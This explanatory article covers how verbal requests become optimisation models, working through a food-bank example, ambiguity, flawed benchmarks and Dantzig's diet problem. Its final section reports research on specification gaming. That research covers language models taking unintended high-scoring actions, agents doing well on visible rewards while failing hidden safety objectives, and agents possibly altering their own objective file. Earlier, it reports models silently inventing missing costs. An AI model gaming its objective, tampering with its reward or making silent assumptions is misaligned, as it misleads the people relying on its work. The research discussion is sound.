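# From a verbal request to an optimisation model: resolving ambiguity about goals, priorities and data

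## What an optimisation model contains

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best choice among those that a set of rules permits. Airlines use it to schedule flights, factories to plan production, and hospitals to design radiation therapy. Software called a solver can find this choice, but only after somebody has written the decision down as an optimisation model, which specifies what can be chosen, what makes one choice better than another, which rules apply and what the relevant numbers are.

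People usually describe a decision in ordinary sentences, not as an optimisation model. For most of the field's history, a trained specialist translated one into the other. A formalising assistant is a system that turns a verbal request into an optimisation model and has a solver work out the answer. Today such a system usually runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Much can go wrong in the translation, mostly because the request leaves open details that the optimisation model must specify.

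### The four parts

Suppose a food bank delivers parcels in two areas, A and B. Its manager tells an assistant, "Use this week's $2,000 to help as many households as we can, fairly, and keep costs down." A parcel costs $4 in A and $10 in B, including delivery. This week, 400 households in A and 200 in B need a parcel.

Gurobi's *Modeling*, a guide from the maker of a widely used commercial solver, lists four components of a model: decision variables, an objective, constraints, and parameters.

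Decision variables are the quantities someone can choose. The food bank chooses the number of parcels for area A (xA) and for area B (xB). Some variables can take any value in a range, while others must be whole numbers. A binary variable can only be 0 or 1 and represents a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to switch a machine on.

The objective is the number that the plan should make as large or as small as possible. The *Guide to Optimization* from NEOS, a free online service for running solvers, defines it as a quantitative measure of performance. "Do some good in the neighbourhood" therefore can't be an objective until someone decides how to measure the good. One possible measure is the number of households helped, which is xA + xB if each household gets one parcel.

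Constraints are the conditions a plan must meet. The food bank cannot spend more than it has, has no use for more parcels in an area than there are households in need, and cannot deliver a negative number of parcels.

Parameters are the numbers supplied to the model, here the two delivery costs, the budget and the two counts of households. Gurobi advises keeping them separate from the rest of the model, so that someone can enter next week's figures without rewriting the rules.

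Put together, the model reads:

- maximise xA + xB
- subject to 4xA + 10xB ≤ 2,000 (dollars available)
- xA ≤ 400 (households in need in A)
- xB ≤ 200 (households in need in B)
- xA ≥ 0 and xB ≥ 0

A solver would accept this model as it stands, but the manager's sentence allows other models too. This one omits "fairly" and includes "keep costs down" only as the $2,000 limit.

### Feasible plans and the best one

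In operations research, the discipline that builds these models, a solution is any choice of values for the variables, however bad, and not just the answer to the problem, as in ordinary speech. Hillier and Lieberman explain this usage in their textbook chapter *Introduction to Linear Programming*. A feasible solution satisfies every constraint, an infeasible solution breaks at least one, and an optimal solution is a feasible one with the best value of the objective. For example, sending 100 parcels to each area costs $1,400 and is feasible, while sending a parcel to everyone costs $3,600 and is infeasible.

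With two variables the whole problem fits on a sheet of graph paper. Put xA on the horizontal axis and xB on the vertical one. The two limits on need mark out a rectangle 400 wide and 200 high. The budget line runs from 500 parcels in A and none in B to none in A and 200 in B, and it slices off most of the rectangle's upper right. What remains is the feasible region, a four-sided shape with corners at (0, 0), (400, 0), (400, 40) and (0, 200). (The limit of 200 on area B turns out to do no work, because $2,000 buys at most 200 parcels there anyway.)

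Plans that help the same number of households lie on parallel sloping lines. As such a line moves outwards, towards higher totals, the last point of the region that it touches is a corner. Every problem of this type whose feasible region is bounded and not empty has at least one optimal corner, so it is enough to compare corners. The four corners here give 0, 400, 440 and 200 households, so the optimal plan is (400, 40). It spends $1,600 on 400 parcels in A and the remaining $400 on 40 parcels in B.

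No plan can do better. Multiplying the budget constraint by 0.1 gives 0.4xA + xB ≤ 200, and multiplying the limit on area A by 0.6 gives 0.6xA ≤ 240. Adding the two gives xA + xB ≤ 440. Each multiplier is also the amount the total would rise if its limit were raised by one. One more dollar in the budget would buy another 0.1 of a parcel in B. One more household in need in A would raise the total by 0.6, because serving it helps one household but takes away $4 that was paying for 0.4 of a parcel in B.

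Real models can have many thousands of variables, far too many to draw. Rajgopal, in *Principles and Applications of Operations Research*, credits the growth of the discipline after the Second World War above all to George Dantzig, who in 1947 devised the simplex algorithm, a procedure that moves from corner to corner as long as the objective improves. By 1960 computers could run it on problems with about 1,000 constraints, and later workstations handled hundreds of thousands. Computing the answer has long since stopped being the hard part for models like the food bank's.

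Some models have no best plan, and others have several. If the manager insisted on a parcel for every household, the cost would be $3,600, which exceeds the budget, so no plan would be feasible. If a parcel cost $4 in both areas, the budget would buy 500 parcels, and every split with between 300 and 400 of them in A would be equally good. If the modeller forgot both the budget and the limits on need, the total could grow without limit. The problem would then be unbounded, which in practice usually means that a rule is missing.

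### Linear and integer programs

The food-bank model is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are sums of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. "Program" here means a plan, not computer code. Hillier and Lieberman list four assumptions behind linear programming, and each could be false for the food bank.

Proportionality means that twice the parcels cost twice as much. Suppose the food bank had to hire a van for $100 before it could send any parcels to B. The first parcel would then cost $110 and each later one $10, so the cost would no longer be proportional. The model can represent this with a binary variable y, equal to 1 if the food bank hires the van and 0 if it does not. The budget becomes 4xA + 10xB + 100y ≤ 2,000, and the limit on B becomes xB ≤ 200y, which forces xB to zero when there is no van. In the best plan, the food bank still hires the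 van but reaches 30 households in B instead of 40, for a total of 430.

Additivity means that the total is the sum of the separate contributions. It fails if one van can serve both areas on a single trip, because delivering to both then costs less than making two separate deliveries.

Divisibility means that fractional values of the variables make sense. The answer above is in whole parcels, but with a budget of $2,005 the linear program's solution would include 40.5 parcels for area B. If all the variables must take whole values, the model is an integer program; if only some must, it is a mixed-integer program. The integer version of the $2,005 problem has the same plan as before, with $5 unspent. Rounding down gives the right answer here, but in larger problems it can give a plan that breaks a constraint or falls well short of the best. Integer programs are in general much harder to solve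 than linear ones.

The fourth assumption, certainty, is that the parameters are known constants. Hillier and Lieberman concede that real applications seldom satisfy it precisely, and recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing a number and seeing whether the plan changes. If only 380 households in A needed a parcel, the food bank could send 48 parcels to B, and the total would fall to 428.

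### Hard and soft constraints, and more than one objective

A hard constraint is a rule that every plan must follow, while a soft constraint is one that a plan may break at a stated penalty. A spoken request may not make clear which kind is meant. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention a client who specifies time windows for a delivery route without saying whether late arrivals are forbidden or merely undesirable.

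In the food bank example, the choice between a hard and a soft constraint can change the best plan. If the manager adds a rule that area B should get at least 100 parcels, the hard constraint is xB ≥ 100, and the best plan becomes 250 parcels in A and 100 in B. The total drops from 440 households to 350. As a soft constraint, the rule needs an extra variable s for the shortfall, with s ≥ 100 − xB and s ≥ 0, and the objective becomes xA + xB − ps, where p is the penalty for each missing parcel, measured in households. Each additional parcel in B uses money that would have bought two and a half parcels in A, so it lowers the total by one and a half households. If p is below 1.5, the solver returns the original plan, with a shortfall of 60 parcels. If p is above 1.5, it returns the same plan as under the hard rule. The plans in between are equally good only when p is exactly 1.5. A manager who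 called the rule soft in the hope of a compromise would not get one from this model, and the manager's request doesn't give the value of p that determines which plan the solver returns.

Often a person wants several things at once, and no plan is best on all of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of plans in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose the food bank wants to help many households and spend little. The first $1,600 buys parcels in A at $4 per household, and the last $400 buys parcels in B at $10 per household. Spending $1,600 to reach 400 households is on the frontier, and so is spending $2,000 to reach 440. Spending $2,000 on 200 parcels in B is not, because the $1,600 plan helps more households for less money. Mathematics alone can't determine which of the first two plans is better, because that depends on whether helping 40 more households is worth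 $400 to the food bank. Only someone who can speak for the food bank can decide that, for instance by giving each objective a weight.

### From analysts to language models

Operations research analysts, who used to do the translating, work largely by talking to people. Rajgopal describes a team that "typically meets several times" to agree on the focus of a project. The team then defines the problem, which he calls in many cases the hardest step. It states the objective, the possible actions and the constraints in words before anyone writes an equation. In Hillier and Lieberman's main example, a glass manufacturer with two new products, the analysts learn the objective from upper management and then need manufacturing, engineering, marketing and accounting staff to supply the numbers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Operations Research Analysts*, counted about 112,100 jobs in the profession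 in 2024 and projects 21 per cent more by 2034.

Automatic formulation became a shared research problem with NL4Opt, a 2022 competition for software that turns word problems into linear programs. Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues (2023) report in *NL4Opt Competition* that the best entry scored 0.899 on a measure of how many objectives and constraints it got right. The organisers afterwards tried ChatGPT on the bare text, and it scored 0.927 without any training on the competition's problems. In *OptiMUS*, AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell (2024) built a system of language-model agents that writes the model, writes the solver code, runs it and repairs the errors. They tested it on longer problems from textbooks and lecture notes.

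These tests used complete descriptions. In a typical NL4Opt problem, which Ramamonjison, Li and colleagues (2022) work through in *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models From Problem Descriptions*, a client has $60,000 to invest. The text gives the return on a trust (7 per cent) and on a savings account (2 per cent), the minimum share for the trust, the maximum share for savings, and the instruction to maximise her return. All four parts of the model are there, and the program only has to recognise them. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues did allow for users who omit common-sense assumptions, such as that a number of employees is a whole number, but those assumptions are obvious, unlike what the food bank's manager means by "fairly".

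Ge and colleagues observe that most earlier benchmarks assume a complete specification, which real business requests rarely include. For *OptiMind* (2025), a team of operations research faculty and doctoral students went through several of the standard test sets four times in a month and found that even these contained problems with missing or ambiguous data, wrong reference answers or no feasible solution. Gurobi's guide warns that when a prompt is ambiguous, the language model will probably make its best guess at the structure, and the guess may not match what the user intended.

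## Why one request fits several models

The food bank's manager asked the assistant to "help as many households as we can, fairly, and keep costs down". The plan that reaches the most households allocates 400 parcels to area A and 40 to area B, which leaves four out of five households in B with nothing. A manager who cares about fairness would probably reject this plan, even though the model is sound and was solved correctly.

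### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose "fairly" means that each area gets the same share of what it needs. Area A has twice as many households in need as area B, so the food bank must send two parcels to A for every one it sends to B, which adds the constraint xA = 2xB to the model. Two parcels in A and one in B cost $18 together. The budget pays for 111 such sets, with $2 left over, so the food bank sends 222 parcels to A and 111 to B and serves 333 households.

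"Keep costs down" can change the objective. The assistant might conclude that the food bank wants to do an adequate job as cheaply as possible, and take "adequate" to mean meeting half of the need in each area. It then minimises 4xA + 10xB, subject to xA ≥ 200 and xB ≥ 100. The best plan is to deliver 200 parcels in A and 100 in B, for $1,800. The manager never mentioned half, but a model that minimises cost needs some minimum level of delivery, because otherwise the cheapest plan is to deliver nothing.

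| Reading | Parcels in A | Parcels in B | Households served | Cost | Share of need met (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve as many households as possible | 400 | 40 | 440 | $2,000 | 100% / 20% |
| Serve an equal share of need in each area | 222 | 111 | 333 | $1,998 | 55.5% / 55.5% |
| Meet half of each area's need at the lowest cost | 200 | 100 | 300 | $1,800 | 50% / 50% |

All three are correct translations of the sentence. One can even defend the household count as fair, since it gives every household the same weight wherever it lives. A solver would report an optimal solution for each, so its output does not show that other readings exist. But switching from the household count to equal shares takes parcels from 178 households in A and gives them to 71 in B. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation semantic uncertainty, meaning that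 several mathematically valid models fit what the person said and the available information does not determine which one the person meant.

### Where the gaps come from

A formulation gap is a question that a request leaves open and whose answer changes the model. Some gaps come from words or sentences with two meanings. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) gives examples from business. "Promotion" can mean a marketing campaign or a better job. An instruction to review "all new and under-performing channels" may cover only channels that are both new and under-performing, or every channel that is either. At the food bank, a "household" could be a family or everyone at one address, and the count of 400 depends on which meaning is used.

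Vague words need more work because they have no short list of meanings to choose from, so someone has to construct a measure. Ozturk Birim and colleagues mention "efficient", which could refer to money, time or staff. "Fairly" is even vaguer. In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) survey many formulas for fairness, from measures of inequality to rules that put the worst-off first. They note that no method is generally accepted and that researchers often select one ad hoc.

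One family of these formulas, alpha fairness, has an adjustable number α that sets how much fairness counts, and the word "fairly" does not specify its value. If u is the share of need that the plan meets in an area, the model maximises the sum over the areas of u^(1−α)/(1−α), or of log u when α is 1. *Operational Research* (2023), a broad review of the field, describes the main cases. At α = 0 only the sum of the shares matters, and the food bank's plan is again 400 and 40. At α = 1 the criterion is proportional fairness, which goes back to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. The food bank then spends $1,000 in each area, buying 250 parcels for A and 100 for B, for a total of 350 households. As α grows without limit, only the area with the smaller share matters, and the plan approaches 222 and 111.

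Researchers who study real food banks have also had to choose between readings. Firouz, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equity-Efficiency Trade-off in Food-Bank Network Operations*, define fairness as an equal fill rate, meaning that each charity receives the same share of its demand. This is the equal-share reading above. They define efficiency as handing out as much donated food as possible without waste, not as keeping costs down. In their example, a food bank has five units of food for two charities with demands of four and eight, but the first can handle only one unit. Keeping fill rates equal then limits both to 25 per cent, so the first charity gets one unit, the second gets two, and the remaining two go to waste.

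Goals can conflict even when each is clear. A food bank can serve more households or spend less, and the manager asked for both. A rule can also conflict with what people actually do. Ozturk Birim and colleagues describe a company whose policy is to pay vendors immediately but whose accounts show every payment deferred by 90 days, so a model of its cash flow has to follow either the policy or the accounts.

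People also leave out rules that seem too obvious to state. Ge and colleagues describe a courier whose client doesn't say whether the route must end where it began. An assistant that assumes it must adds a constraint without checking. At the food bank, everybody knows that a household needs only one parcel a week. A model without that rule would allocate 500 parcels to the 400 households in A and none to B, and would count 500 households as served.

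A missing number is easier to notice than a wrong one. She and her colleagues imagine a production planner who reports the factory's regular working capacity but forgets the overtime already scheduled. The resulting model may recommend outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself.

Words such as "every", "all" and "half" often have ambiguous scope. If every regional manager needs two assistants, ten managers may need twenty assistants or may share the same two. The cheapest plan for the food bank depended on meeting half of the need *in each area*. If the manager had meant half of the need overall, the best plan would be 300 parcels in A and none in B, for $1,200. The time span also matters. Saving $200 is worth up to 50 parcels in A if the food bank can carry unspent money into next week, but it has no benefit if the food bank loses whatever it doesn't spend.

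A person may state a rule without saying how firm it is. Ge and colleagues give the example of a factory with a demand of 1,000 units in some period. The factory might have to deliver all 1,000 on time, or it might be allowed to deliver some late, perhaps at a penalty. A model that allows late delivery needs extra variables to track the backlog.

Gaps in a request are hardest to fill when the person has not yet decided what they want. The manager may never have considered how many fewer households in A the food bank should serve in order to reach one more in B. Vagueness can also be deliberate. Ozturk Birim and colleagues point to management research that treats ambiguity as an asset, because it preserves flexibility and lets people with different interests agree. For example, the volunteers in both areas can all support "fairly", even though some of them might object to 222 and 111.

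Ge and colleagues instead sort gaps by the part of the problem they affect: objectives and trade-offs, the scope of the decision, operating constraints, time boundaries, relationships between decisions, and whether rules are hard or soft. Their list is useful for checking that nothing is missing, but sorting by cause is more useful for deciding where an answer might come from. Context can often show which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended, and a ledger can supply a missing cost, but only somebody who speaks for the food bank can say what it means by "fair".

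### When a request is complete

How would an assistant know that no gaps remain? Ge and colleagues propose a definition. Let P be the request, together with everything the person has said since. Let B(P) be the set of plausible ways to fill in what P leaves out. Each such completion c leads to a formulation structure φ(P, c), which consists of the decision variables, the objective, the constraints and any other structural features of the model. The request is formulation-complete if

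|{φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P)}| = 1,

which means that all plausible completions give the same structure. If they can give more than one, the request is formulation-incomplete.

The manager's sentence fails this test because it has at least three plausible completions with different structures. A request with ten independent yes-or-no gaps could produce up to 1,024 structures. But not every loose phrase is a gap. Ge and colleagues note that if a factory has 15,000 production hours available, that figure must be an upper limit, even though nobody has said "at most".

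The definition depends heavily on B(P), and the mathematics doesn't determine what belongs in it. Somebody has to decide which completions are plausible, because an assistant that can think of only one will declare every request complete, while one that admits every conceivable completion will never finish asking. For OR-Clarify, the test built on their definition, Ge and colleagues hide some of the facts in a complete problem, so they know in advance what is missing, but an assistant working for a food bank has no complete version to consult.

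One alternative is to rely on convention. *TriVAL* (2026) describes a system that lists the ambiguities in a problem and settles each one from the context, the stated facts and standard modelling practice, without asking the user. This seems reasonable for many small points, such as assuming that a delivery can't contain a negative number of parcels. It works badly for "fairly", because there is no standard practice to follow.

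Another option is to translate the same text several times and check whether the results agree. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this with 64 written requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients with kidney failure. A program translated each requirement into formal logic five times, and a solver checked whether the versions were equivalent. The versions disagreed for twelve requirements. For instance, one rule for detecting air covered flows of 0 to 200 millilitres a minute and the next covered 200 to 400, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. After the system clarified the wording, all the versions agreed.

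An assistant could formulate the same business request as a model several times, and differences between the models would be good evidence of a gap in the request. Agreement is weaker evidence that the request is complete, because the assistant may make the same unsupported assumption every time. If the models agree after a clarification, the person still has to confirm that the new wording is what they wanted.

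A request can also describe a problem with exactly one plausible structure and still lead to a wrong model, as may have happened with the planner who forgot the overtime. She and colleagues therefore use a related but stricter idea, calling a description source-sufficient if it contains enough evidence to determine every necessary correction, including corrections to numbers. For example, a budget of "approximately 80" suggests that the figure may be off. An assistant can correct it if the exact total appears elsewhere in the description, but otherwise has to ask. In an exploratory experiment, She and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.1 one, two or three faulty descriptions of the same problem. It was much more accurate with more descriptions, presumably because a fact that one description got wrong could appear correctly in another.

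### Complete in structure, but without numbers

Ge and colleagues' definition concerns structure, so a request can satisfy it even if some of the numbers are missing. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an abstract model, whose parameters are symbols, from a concrete model, whose parameters have values. The food bank could write an abstract model today, using cA and cB for the two delivery costs. Xiao and colleagues say that abstract models are more common in industry.

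Missing values can change the best plan even when the model's structure is settled. If a parcel in B cost $3 instead of $10, the model that counts households would have the same structure, but the best plan would be 350 parcels in A and 200 in B. Similarly, if the manager has said that area B should get at least 100 parcels and that the rule is soft, the penalty for each parcel below 100 is still unknown, and it determines whether B gets 40 parcels or 100.

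The boundary between structure and numbers is not sharp, either. Adding a fee for hiring a van for area B changes the model's structure, because the fee requires a yes-or-no variable. But a model with a fee of zero gives the same plans as a model with no fee, so whether the food bank must hire a van can also be treated as a question about the size of the fee.

*SAILOR* (2026) studies requests in which costs, capacities, demands or penalties are missing or only implied. It assumes that users, when asked a concrete question, can supply a value they didn't know to mention at first. This is plausible for a delivery cost, which somebody can look up, but less so for a penalty, because the right value depends on a trade-off the user may never have considered. A later section covers methods for finding and estimating missing numbers.

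### What experts found in standard test problems

Gaps can appear even in problems that are supposed to be complete, not just in those that busy clients describe carelessly. Experts who reviewed standard test problems for *OptiMind* found faults in about half of them. The problems came from three test sets: IndustryOR, which has 100 problems from industry; the harder part of a collection called Mamo; and OptMATH, whose problems come largely from a language model.

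| Test set | Faulty problems | Missing data | Ambiguous description | Unclear whether units must be whole | Wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 50 (50%) | 0 | 11 | 4 | 25 |
| Mamo-Complex | 106 (51%) | 15 | 3 | 43 | 42 |
| OptMATH | 68 (41%) | 48 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

Some problems had more than one fault, and a few had faults of other kinds, such as having no feasible solution. Half of the faulty problems in IndustryOR have wrong reference answers, which are mistakes by the person or program that solved the exercise rather than gaps in the request. In OptMATH, most of the faults are gaps in the request.

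A facility-location problem in IndustryOR had two goals, minimising costs and maximising the area covered, but did not specify how to trade one against the other. Another problem had no objective, so the experts added one, to minimise pollution. In OptMATH, an airline problem listed the cost of assigning one aircraft to each of two routes, then wrote "and so on" in place of the remaining data.

OpenAI's o-series models, a line of language models trained to reason at length before answering, filled such blanks with plausible values and solved the problem. The *OptiMind* team copied the invented values into the problem text and checked the results by hand. In one repaired airline exercise, the original text gave three of the 42 assignment costs. The other 39 are invented, and most of them rise or fall in steps of 111.

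Inventing costs is harmless in an exercise, where any consistent numbers will do, but a plan based on invented costs could be expensive for a real airline. In that setting, they would be silent assumptions, meaning values or rules that an assistant adopts without asking or telling the person. The same problem affects the material that developers use to train formulating systems. When the team used o4-mini to check 2,700 training problems associated with IndustryOR for missing values, the model flagged 180 as incomplete.

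Even the repaired problems can be read in several ways. *OptiMind* gives the example of a company that makes two products. Each unit of A earns £30 and takes 6 hours to make, while each unit of B earns £10 and takes 3 hours. The company has 40 hours a week and must make at least three times as many units of B as of A. A unit of A takes up four times as much storage space as a unit of B, and the company can store at most four units of A. The original reference answer was a profit of £146.67, and the experts changed it to £160.

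The problem is presented as a case of whole versus fractional units, but both answers involve fractions of a product. They differ because the sentence about storage can be read in two ways. If the two products share one store, with room for four units of A or sixteen of B, the best profit is £146.67. If the limit applies only to A, it is £160. Requiring whole units lowers these figures to £140 and £150. The exercise therefore has four defensible answers, and if the answer key listed only one, a system that gave any of the other three would have failed.

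Correcting the test sets raised average accuracy from between 40 and 60 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent, with the same language model (gpt-oss-20b) and the same solving method. Part of the increase comes from replacing wrong answers in the key, and part from supplying information that the original problems lacked, which makes the task easier. The published figures don't separate the two effects, so they don't show how often the model was marked wrong for a defensible reading of an ambiguous problem.

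An independent review by Xiao and colleagues supports the general finding. Eleven experts looked for errors in seven test sets, and at least three people confirmed each error. They found errors in at least 54 per cent of IndustryOR, 26 per cent of NL4Opt and 24 per cent of Mamo's harder problems. The Mamo figure is less than half of what the *OptiMind* team found, probably because that team counted 43 problems in which it was unclear whether quantities had to be whole numbers. Xiao and colleagues do not list this among their main causes of error. Expert reviewers may therefore disagree about which readings are plausible enough to count.

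The cleaned sets keep several accepted answers for some problems with more than one reasonable reading, and a system gets full marks for matching any of them. This is fairer than accepting only one, but a system that notices the choice gets no more credit than one that silently picks a reading.

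## What a solver does with an incomplete goal

In the early 1950s a doctor advised George Dantzig, the inventor of the simplex algorithm, to lose weight. Dantzig had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and he decided to use its computer to plan his meals by linear programming. A colleague was sceptical, arguing that people solve such models "for others to follow, not for ourselves".

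### Dantzig's diet

In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls that he wanted only to avoid being hungry and wasn't interested in saving money. He therefore chose to maximise the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The plan could use more than 500 foods and had to meet his nutritional requirements on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He told his wife, Anne, to cook whatever the computer recommended.

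| Run | What the diet included | Why | Rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar a water content of zero, so all of its weight counted as filling | Vinegar is not a food |
| 2 | 200 bouillon cubes a day | The nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt | At most three cubes a day |
| 3 | Two pounds of bran a day | Nothing limited bran | A cap on bran (Anne offered a couple of cupfuls) |
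| 4 | Two pounds of blackstrap molasses | Its nutritional content was apparently close to that of bran | None, because Anne took over |

The rest of each menu was plausible. Dantzig tried the bouillon, starting with four cubes in a cup of hot water, and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Anne eventually devised a diet for him, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

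The vinegar came from an error in the data and the bouillon from a missing rule, but the solver treated them alike, since it had no information beyond the numbers and rules in the model. Dantzig's repairs were also narrow. Each one dealt with a single food and left out the reason for objecting to it, so when he capped bran, the next run substituted molasses. A limit on salt would have ruled out the bouillon and every other very salty food as well. Dantzig thought of such a limit only after he had tasted the bouillon. (People are generally poor at listing what they care about, as the next section discusses.)

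An earlier version of the diet problem gives some idea of how much an omitted goal can be worth. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would meet nine nutritional requirements, choosing from 77 foods, and found one for $39.93 a year. Two years later, the first large test of the simplex algorithm found the true minimum, $39.69. Professional dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive. Stigler, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, attributed the difference to the dieticians' concern for taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. If he was right, those considerations, which his model left out, made up between half and two-thirds of the cost of the dieticians' diets.

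### Counting parcels instead of households

The food bank's model would fail in the same way without the rule that a household needs only one parcel a week. The budget would then be the only limit, so the feasible region would be a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (500, 0) and (0, 200). The solver would return (500, 0), which leaves area B with nothing.

Only 400 households in A need a parcel, so 100 parcels are surplus. The solver reports a total of 500, but the plan serves only 400 households, and a plan from the correct model would have served 440. Leaving out the rule therefore raises the reported total by 60 but reduces the number of households served by 40.

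This error would not show up in every week's plan. With a budget of $1,600 or less, the faulty model and the correct one give the same answer, because the money buys no more parcels than area A can use. In a week with $1,200, for example, both send 300 parcels to A. The food bank could use the faulty model for months and discover the problem only when a large donation raised the budget above $1,600.

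### Why omissions lead to extreme plans

As the first section explained, a solver can look for the best plan among the corners of the feasible region. A plan at a corner reaches some of the limits, and it tends to have little variety. For example, a diet problem with nine requirements and 77 foods always has an optimal diet with at most nine foods, so any further variety has to come from additional rules or a different objective.

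Computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser will often set the others to extreme values, and "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

The word "often" is needed because sacrificing an omitted good benefits the solution only if it improves the objective. Suppose the food bank could also send a smaller parcel to households in A, for $3 instead of $4. The objective counts households, regardless of how much food they get, so the solver would choose the smaller parcel for all 400. The $400 saved would pay for 40 more parcels in B, raising the total from 440 to 480. But if the smaller parcel also cost $4, both sizes would give the same total, and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

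The same geometry applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes each way of behaving by how often the program takes each action in each situation. Together, these descriptions form a many-sided region like the food bank's, and the reward is a linear function on it. As the program earns more of the stated reward, the true reward may rise too at first and then stop rising. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

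### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple mathematical model to examine how bad the result can get. A state s of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with every one of them. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, having more of one attribute means having less of another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ. The person gives a machine a proxy objective, a stand-in for U that includes only J of the L attributes, and the machine keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

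Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose some unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome can be as bad as one likes:

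- For every level of utility u, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

Under these conditions, for any u, however low, optimising any proxy that omits something eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below. The first condition is also necessary, because if it fails, the machine can pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit without this guaranteed loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of a favoured attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, and the machine keeps making the trade after it is no longer worthwhile.

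They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the service optimises a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy's optimum has revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total utility of 14.1, whereas setting all four to 5 gives 20.

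An ordinary business problem usually fails to meet the conditions of the second theorem. The food bank can't send a negative number of parcels, and its smallest parcel still has food in it, so the floors are not low. Its objective and budget are also linear, with no diminishing returns. Without the floors, the food bank could keep replacing a parcel in B with one in A, saving $6 each time without changing the total, so the set of affordable plans with a given total is unbounded and therefore not compact. The utility function doesn't fit either, because the 401st parcel in A has no value to anyone. In the example, forgetting the one-parcel rule means 40 fewer households get a parcel, and further computing would not increase that loss.

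This is reassuring only about the quantities that the model's limits bound. Dantzig's model had no variable for his blood pressure, and eating 200 bouillon cubes could have seriously harmed him. Similarly, the worst outcome of a delivery schedule that ignores drivers' tiredness is a fatal accident, even if the numbers in the model look modest.

### Specification gaming

AI researchers call a related problem specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a program playing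 a boat-racing game received points for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to circle round hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

In both cases, as in Dantzig's diet, the optimiser did well on a measure that left something out, which requires no wish to cheat. A solver has no intentions and searches only the feasible set that somebody has written down. Dantzig's solver could return only quantities of the listed foods. Every absurd menu was already a feasible plan in his model, so in principle someone could have found it by inspecting the model beforehand. This makes systematic checks for loopholes possible.

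A learning agent can find ways to meet its objective that its designers never modelled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. They regard the underlying problem as a "failure of abstraction", a false assumption about the world that the designers may not have known they were making. The zero in Dantzig's data for vinegar was a similar error, but it was an entry in a table that he could look up. Unlike a solver that only chooses xA and xB, an agent acting in the real world might also change the objective itself, for instance by altering the computer file that stores it or by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

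Similarly, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to bring about a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. They acknowledge that most known examples of misspecified objectives are benign and that changing the objective usually fixes them. The food bank's problem remains benign because a solver, though it may be extremely good at optimising, controls only a narrow range of decisions.

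Unlike the solver, the formalising assistant usually runs on a language model that was itself trained on rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. Every leading model they tested took such actions at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that this training raised the rate of such actions by 32 to 170 per cent. A second study, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that leading models earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives, even without any training on the tasks.

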